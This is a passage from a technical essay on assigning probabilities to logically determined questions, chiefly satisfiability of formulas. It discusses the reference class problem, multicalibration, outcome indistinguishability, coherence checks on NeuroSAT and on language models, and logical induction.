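Kosoy and Appel suggest thinking of advice as slow preparation for an algorithm that then answers quickly. A trained network seems to fit this description. For example, the exchangeable network for satisfiability was slow to train but then quickly made a forecast for each formula with the same weights. Kosoy and Appel do not apply the idea to neural networks, so treating the weights as advice is an interpretation.

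The analogy is also loose. NeuroSAT's 430,000 weights hold far more than 20 bits of information, although the theory also allows longer advice. More importantly, the existence proof uses the best advice of a given length, whereas training finds only weights that gradient descent can reach. For parity, this difference is enormous. A trained network is therefore one of the competitors Q in the definition, and it is an optimal estimator only if no fast method beats it. Its Brier score shows that a problem is at least that predictable, but it can't rule out a better fast forecast.

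### When the generator already knows the answer

Researchers can avoid running a slow solver on every training example by constructing examples whose answers they already know. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) argue in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* that any fast way of doing this for an NP-hard problem (one at least as hard as every problem in NP) produces examples of an easier problem.

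The argument assumes that NP differs from coNP. NP contains the problems for which every yes answer has a short proof that is quick to check, and coNP contains those for which every no answer has one. For example, a satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable. If the assumption is true, some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof that they are unsatisfiable. Most complexity theorists believe the assumption, but it is unproven, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP.

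Suppose a fast randomised program outputs formulas with correct labels. The random bits it used for a formula are a short proof of its label, whether "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", because anyone can rerun the program with those bits and check that it produces the same formula and label. Classifying the program's formulas is therefore a problem in both NP and coNP. If it were as hard as satisfiability in general, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof, contradicting the assumption. The assumption also implies that the program can never produce some unsatisfiable formulas.

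A recent example is Gal and colleagues' generator, which puts the same kind of eight-clause contradiction in every unsatisfiable formula. A program can find this contradiction by sorting the clauses, without searching for an assignment, so classifying these formulas is far easier than solving satisfiability in general.

Yehuda and colleagues tested the effect on database queries. Their network had to decide whether every result of one query must also be a result of another, whatever the database contains. This problem is NP-complete. They labelled a small set of query pairs with a theorem prover and made 99 variants of each pair by rewriting it in ways that preserve the answer. After training on 15 million pairs, the network was right on 94.2% of new pairs made in the same way. Its accuracy was lower on the full set of 537 million pairs of very short queries, even though always answering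 "no" would be right on over 90% of those. It was lower still on a balanced set of longer queries, so the 94.2% did not measure success on the original problem.

An easier problem can still be hard. At one extreme, Yehuda and colleagues construct an artificial problem for which the first bit of almost every example from any fast generator reveals the answer. Hard-core bits are at the other extreme. A program can choose x, compute f(x), pick the positions and label the example immediately, yet no fast algorithm can predict the label noticeably better than chance. Kosoy and Appel compare such problems to an exam in which the examiner knows the answers but the student can't easily find them.

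The theorem doesn't cover examples labelled by a slow solver, so it gives no reason to doubt the accuracy figures for threshold formulas. It also doesn't cover training methods that need no labels, such as some forms of reinforcement learning. It doesn't show how common the missing formulas are, and they may be rare in the collection a user cares about. But when the same fast generator supplies both the training and the test formulas, a high score shows only that the network can classify that generator's formulas. Testing on solver-labelled formulas from another source can reveal whether the network fails on other formulas, but only at sizes the solver can handle.

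## Does a reliable frequency justify a probability for one particular formula?

Suppose a chip company keeps a record of every formula its solver has finished. Some come from randomly wired circuits, which the engineers generate to test their tools. Others are equivalence checks, which determine whether a circuit and its optimised version can ever give different outputs. An equivalence check is satisfiable only if the optimisation introduced a bug, so most are unsatisfiable.

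The company has one calibrated predictor for random-circuit formulas and another for equivalence checks. Both apply to a new formula that is an equivalence check on a randomly wired circuit. The random-circuit predictor gives it a 70% chance of being satisfiable, and 700 of the 1,000 earlier random-circuit formulas with that forecast were satisfiable. The equivalence-check predictor gives it a 5% chance, and 50 of the 1,000 earlier checks with that forecast were satisfiable. Each forecast matches the observed frequency, but the formula is either satisfiable or not, and 70% and 5% can't both be the right credence that it is.

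The conflict affects whether the engineers should run the solver. If running it costs $100 and missing a bug costs $1,000, the run is worthwhile when the chance of a bug exceeds 10%, so they should run it at 70% but not at 5%.

### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025), it arises when something belongs to two groups with different frequencies and neither group contains the other. One of the paper's examples is a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 10 paid. Ten spectators are boy scouts, and nine of them paid. Three spectators are Canadian, and two of them paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The probability that he didn't pay seems to be 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether we count him as a spectator, a scout or a Canadian.

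In this example, however, the counts prove that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so at least one payer must be both a scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. Anyone who gave him a 10% chance of not having paid was logically uncertain, because the known facts ruled it out.

Similar counting shows how far the company's predictors can conflict. Of any formulas that appear in both groups of 1,000, at most 50 are satisfiable, because only 50 of the equivalence checks are. At most 300 are unsatisfiable, because only 300 of the random-circuit formulas are. The groups can therefore share at most 350 formulas. If they share 100, anywhere from 0% to 50% of those can be satisfiable, and if they share only 40, any percentage is possible.

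The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. The class of people exactly like a given person contains only that person, so it provides no useful statistics. For a formula, the narrowest class is the formula itself, and its frequency of satisfiability is 0 or 1. Running a solver could determine which, but a forecast is meant to avoid that. Wesley Salmon required a class that no further division could split into parts with different frequencies. Only classes whose formulas are all satisfiable or all unsatisfiable meet this condition. A probability between 0 and 1 therefore makes sense only if we limit the ways of dividing formulas to those that a reasoner can compute in the time available.

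### Giving probabilities only to families

One response is that only a family of formulas has a probability. Richard von Mises, who based probability on long sequences of similar cases, took this position. This view removes the contradiction because 70% and 5% describe different families. It also fits the evidence, since solving one formula can't refute either number.

The company can still decide by choosing a policy for a whole family. Suppose that 100 of its solved formulas are in both groups, and 20 of those are satisfiable. For the 1,000 equivalence checks with a 5% forecast, running the solver on all of them would cost $100,000, and skipping all of them would cost $50,000 in missed bugs. Running it only on the 100 checks of random circuits would cost $10,000, plus $30,000 for the 30 bugs missed, for a total of $40,000. This policy justifies running the solver on the new formula without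 assigning that formula its own probability.

But the choice of family still matters, because a company that looked only at equivalence checks as a whole would have skipped the run. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that other interpretations of probability, including some that treat it as degree of belief, face versions of the same problem. His solution is to treat every probability as conditional. The formula can then have one probability given that it is an equivalence check and another given that it comes from a random circuit, without contradiction. He concedes that this doesn't settle which conditional probability should guide someone's beliefs.

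### Credence for a limited reasoner

Another response treats the number as the credence of a reasoner who hasn't had time to work out the answer. According to *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), the statistician I. J. Good proposed a weaker form of coherence for such reasoners in 1950. Hacking's "personally possible" worlds, from the first section, are a later proposal of this kind. In 1964, Haim Gaifman gave a formal account of the fully coherent beliefs that a reasoner might approach with unlimited time. He later proposed requiring coherence only relative to the deductions a reasoner can make.

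On this view, a credence of 20% can be reasonable even though the formula's answer is fixed. The reasoner should use every relevant feature it can compute in time. It knows that the formula is an equivalence check and comes from a random circuit, so it would be ignoring one of these facts if it adopted either predictor's number.

Combining the two numbers requires an assumption. The simplest is that, among satisfiable formulas and among unsatisfiable ones, the evidence behind one forecast is independent of the evidence behind the other. Writing the odds as p/(1 − p), Bayes' theorem then gives

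combined odds = (odds from one forecast × odds from the other) / base-rate odds

Odds of 0.7/0.3 and 0.05/0.95 multiply to about 0.123, which is then divided by the base-rate odds. If half of the company's formulas are satisfiable, the base-rate odds are 1 and the combined probability is 11%. If only a fifth are, the base-rate odds are 0.25 and the combined probability is 33%. The independence assumption may also be false. For instance, optimisers might make far more mistakes on random circuits than on ordinary ones. Only data from formulas in both groups can show whether they do.

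Calling the number a credence therefore doesn't determine what it should be. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan, 2023) makes this objection to a similar proposal in medicine. Devanesan thinks the hard part is deciding which objective considerations should count in the individual case.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration, which earlier helped correct confidence in generated code, gives a partial answer because it makes a single predictor match the observed frequencies in many reference classes at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* as a protection against discrimination. A lender's forecasts could be calibrated for a poor community if they gave every member the community's average chance of repaying a loan, but this would be unfair to members who are good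 risks. If a simple computation can identify those members, the forecasts should be calibrated for them too.

The definition starts with a list of groups. A predictor is multicalibrated with tolerance α if, for every group S on the list and every forecast v,

| share of yes answers among members of S with forecast v − v | ≤ α

The exact definition allows exceptions for a small fraction of each group, because a forecast given to only a few cases cannot be tested reliably.

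Suppose the company's list contains both the random-circuit formulas and the equivalence checks, and a single predictor replaces the two old ones. The table shows its forecasts if it gives the same number to all formulas of the same kind and the tolerance is close to zero.

| Formulas | Number | Satisfiable | Old forecast | Multicalibrated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits, other questions | 900 | 680 | 70% | 75.6% |
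| Equivalence checks on random circuits | 100 | 20 | 70% or 5% | 20% |
| Equivalence checks on other circuits | 900 | 30 | 5% | 3.3% |

The new formula gets 20% even if the overlap has no entry of its own on the list. If the predictor gave all the random-circuit formulas 70%, the equivalence checks with a 70% forecast would be the 100 in the overlap. Only 20% of those are satisfiable, so the predictor would be miscalibrated on equivalence checks. Giving all the equivalence checks 5% would likewise make it miscalibrated on random-circuit formulas.

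Hébert-Johnson and colleagues construct such a predictor with an algorithm that looks for a group and a forecast where the observed frequency is too far from the forecast, shifts those forecasts, and repeats. If the average error is d on a share μ of all cases, removing it lowers the Brier score by d²μ. For example, changing the forecast for the 100 overlapping formulas from 70% to 20% lowers the score over all 1,900 formulas by 0.25 × 100/1,900, or about 0.013. Because the Brier score can't go below zero, the corrections must end.

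The number of solved examples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding groups requires few extra examples. But in the simplest version of the analysis, the bound on the number of examples grows with the sixth power of 1/α, so halving the tolerance α multiplies the bound by 64, as does halving the size of the smallest group. The running time grows in proportion to the number of groups.

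### When two good predictors disagree

Two predictors can both be multicalibrated on the same list and still disagree about many formulas. Roth and Tolbert explain how to use the disagreement as a new reference class. Suppose two predictors differ by more than ε on at least a fraction ε of all cases. Split those cases into two sets according to which predictor gives the higher forecast. At least one of these sets contains at least a fraction ε/2 of all cases. The predictors' average forecasts on that set differ by more than ε, so at least one of the averages must differ from the true frequency there by more than ε/2.

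The company's old predictors differ by 65 percentage points on the overlapping formulas, so at least one had to be wrong by 32.5 points or more. Their actual errors were 50 and 15 points.

Correcting the errors and repeating the comparison eventually produces two predictors that rarely disagree by much. Roth and Tolbert estimate that if the predictors start with a Brier score of at most 0.1, the procedure needs on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 solved examples to make them agree within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases. A solver could produce that many examples in about 19 hours at the speed Gal and colleagues measured for random formulas with 250 variables, but no such supply exists for large industrial formulas.

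This doesn't solve the problem for a single case, as Roth and Tolbert acknowledge. If the new formula were the first equivalence check on a random circuit, there would be no frequency for the overlap. The 20% also depends on which groups are on the list. Suppose 20 of the 100 overlapping formulas have an unusually deep circuit, and 12 of those are satisfiable, compared with 8 of the other 80. Adding circuit depth to the list would change the new formula's forecast to 60% if its circuit is unusually deep and 10% if it isn't, and further features could change it again. With enough data, each useful division improves the average score, but the process has no natural stopping point short of solving the formula.

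### Forecasts that no fast test can refute

Perhaps a probability is good enough if no fast test can tell its forecasts from reality. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) develop this idea in *Outcome Indistinguishability*. A test receives an instance and a yes-or-no answer. The answer is either the true one or the result of tossing a coin that comes up "yes" with the forecast probability. The test then outputs 0 or 1. Forecasts are outcome-indistinguishable for a set of tests if, for every test A in the set,

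| Pr[A outputs 1 with the true answer] − Pr[A outputs 1 with the simulated answer] | ≤ ε

The definition applies even when every answer is already determined. Like the optimal estimators of the previous section, it allows a forecast of 50% for every instance if half of the answers are yes but no efficient observer can tell which ones.

If the tests are given the forecast for their instance, this requirement is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, with each set of tests corresponding to a list of groups. For example, a test might output 1 if the formula is an equivalence check on a random circuit and the answer is "satisfiable". Over the company's 1,900 formulas, it outputs 1 for 20 of the true answers, or 1.1%. If the forecast for the overlap were 70%, it would output 1 for about 70 of the simulated answers, or 3.7%. The difference of 2.6 percentage points refutes the forecast if ε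 is 1%, but not if ε is 3%.

A test that recognises only the new formula is very fast, since it just compares its input with a stored copy. But if that formula is one of 1,900 equally likely ones, changing its forecast from 0% to 100% changes the test's output by at most 1/1,900, or about 0.05 percentage points. At a tolerance of 1%, the predictor can give this formula any probability and still pass this test.

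The predictor also needs more computation than the tests it must pass. Dwork and colleagues prove that a circuit 1/ε² times as large as the largest test is enough, up to a constant factor. When ε is 1%, 1/ε² is 10,000. A test with much more time could run a solver on each formula and reject nearly any forecast between 0 and 1.

### What frequencies leave out

Calibrated forecasts can still contradict each other. Suppose half of a set of formulas are satisfiable, and a forecaster can read each formula either as a list of clauses or as a circuit diagram. It gives 50% to every list and either 80% or 20% to every diagram, and both sets of forecasts are calibrated. But some formulas then get 50% in one notation and 80% in the other. For any of these, someone could buy a bet from the forecaster for 50 cents that pays a dollar if the formula is satisfiable, sell it back for 80 cents, and make 30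 cents whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

Multicalibration can detect this if the set of groups it checks is rich enough. Among the clause lists whose diagrams get a forecast of 80%, the predictor forecasts 50%, but 80% are satisfiable. To identify this group, a test has to translate each formula and query the predictor again. Dwork and colleagues consider tests that can make such queries, but prove that, under plausible assumptions, a predictor that passes them can require far more computation.

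Unlike calibration, coherence constrains credences about a single formula. Suppose a language model gives 80% to "this formula is satisfiable" and 40% to "this formula is unsatisfiable". The nearest pair that adds up to 100% is 70% and 30%. Switching to that pair lowers the sum of the two squared errors from 0.20 to 0.18 if the formula is satisfiable, and from 1.00 to 0.98 if it is unsatisfiable. We therefore know that the correction helps without solving the formula. But the correction doesn't show whether 70% is a reasonable credence.

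Giving all equivalent formulas the same credence would require logical omniscience, as the first section explained, so a fair check must use only relationships that are quick to recognise. Several are easy to test on a trained model:

- Add a clause that follows from two others. For example, (a or b) and (not a or c) together imply (b or c), so adding this clause changes nothing about which assignments work. The probability of satisfiability should stay the same.
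- Ask separately whether the formula is satisfiable and whether it is unsatisfiable. The two probabilities should add up to 1.
- Ask for the probabilities that a program prints 0 and that it prints 1. They should add up to at most 1.
- Remove a literal from a clause that has at least two. This makes the clause harder to satisfy, so the probability of satisfiability should not rise.

A network with a single output passes the second check automatically, because its probability for "unsatisfiable" is 1 minus its probability for "satisfiable". The check is informative for language models, which can answer separately whether a formula is satisfiable and whether it is unsatisfiable. The second question can't be replaced with whether the formula's negation is satisfiable, because a formula and its negation can both be satisfiable.

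### Coherence checks on trained models

Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, tested how NeuroSAT responds to small edits that leave the correct answer unchanged. For satisfiable formulas, they added or removed literals while keeping at least one literal in every clause true under a known satisfying assignment. They chose the edits to mislead the network as much as possible. Changing 0.2% of the literals, or about two in a typical formula with 40 variables, made NeuroSAT miss more than half of the satisfiable formulas. The same number of random edits had almost no effect.

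This is a serious weakness, but not necessarily incoherence, because the edited formula isn't equivalent to the original, and only someone who knows the satisfying assignment can see that the edit leaves the formula satisfiable. In NeuroSAT's training pairs, changing a single literal changes whether the formula is satisfiable.

Another of their experiments comes closer to a coherence check. They removed literals from unsatisfiable formulas, which can only make the clauses harder to satisfy, yet NeuroSAT classified about 30% of the resulting formulas as satisfiable. If it had classified the original of such a formula correctly, its probability of satisfiability rose when it should not have. When Cameron and colleagues deleted clauses, the predicted probability generally moved in the right direction, but they chose the clauses at random instead of searching for the worst case.

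For language models, the most direct checks concern everyday facts. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) asked four small models about topics such as capital cities and mountain heights. He compared each model's credence in a claim when asked in Russian with yes-or-no answers and in English with true-or-false answers. The two credences differed on average by about 30 percentage points for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 13 points for one with 7 billion. For the larger model, the sum of the credences in a claim and its negation typically differed from 100% by 8 or 21 points, depending on the format.

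The larger model's answers about capitals were almost perfectly coherent. It was less reliable on mountain heights and river lengths, where it often switched between near-certain yes and near-certain no. A model can also be coherent and wrong, because it passes the negation check if it is certain of a wrong answer and equally certain that the answer's negation is false. Dragonevskiy found that the larger model was nearly certain about almost everything, which explains part of its good scores.

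He then trained the smaller model with a penalty equal to the profit a bettor could make from its inconsistencies. In two of the first four runs, the model became coherent but less accurate. Some of the coherence came from giving every claim about 50%, and some from extreme credences unrelated to the truth. Adding a Brier score on claims with known answers mostly prevented this. Over ten runs, the average gap between the two question formats was then 8 points, compared with 23 after ordinary training, and accuracy on new facts was 85% instead of 83%. With the Brier score but no penalty for inconsistency, the gap didn't shrink.

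*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checked whether models' probabilities for individual claims were compatible with their conditional probabilities. At most 0.21% of the pairs of claims it measured were exactly coherent. Making the probabilities coherent typically required small changes, of 1.5 percentage points for claims about the locations of cities, 5.2 for the uses of medicines and 6.2 for the meanings of words.

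No one seems to have published checks of this kind on language models' probabilities for satisfiability or program outputs. Experiments that rewrite programs without changing their behavior have measured accuracy, not whether the model's probabilities stay the same.

### Logical induction

The theory of logical induction derives both calibration and coherence from a single condition about betting. Each day, a reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for each of many logical claims, while a slow process proves more and more theorems. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true. A trader is a strategy, which a polynomial-time program can generate, for buying and selling these shares. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can win unlimited money at limited risk, which is the condition from the first section.

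This rules out regular mistakes. Suppose equivalence checks on random circuits keep arriving forever, the solver eventually finishes each one, and 20% are satisfiable. If the reasoner always charges 5 cents for "this formula is satisfiable", a trader who keeps buying shares gains an average of 15 cents on each. The trader's total gain would grow without limit, so a logical inductor can't keep making this mistake.

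Traders can also exploit probabilities that are inconsistent in a regular way. If a program never prints both 0 and 1 on the same input, a logical inductor learns to give the two outputs probabilities that add up to at most about 1, even for inputs the program hasn't been run on. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm with these properties exists, but describe it as impractical. Its guarantees hold only in the limit or after an unspecified and possibly very long time.

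A trader can make only a limited profit on a single formula that the solver will eventually settle, so mispricing that formula can't by itself violate the condition. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. Today's price for the company's new formula could therefore be 5, 70 or 99 cents without violating the condition.
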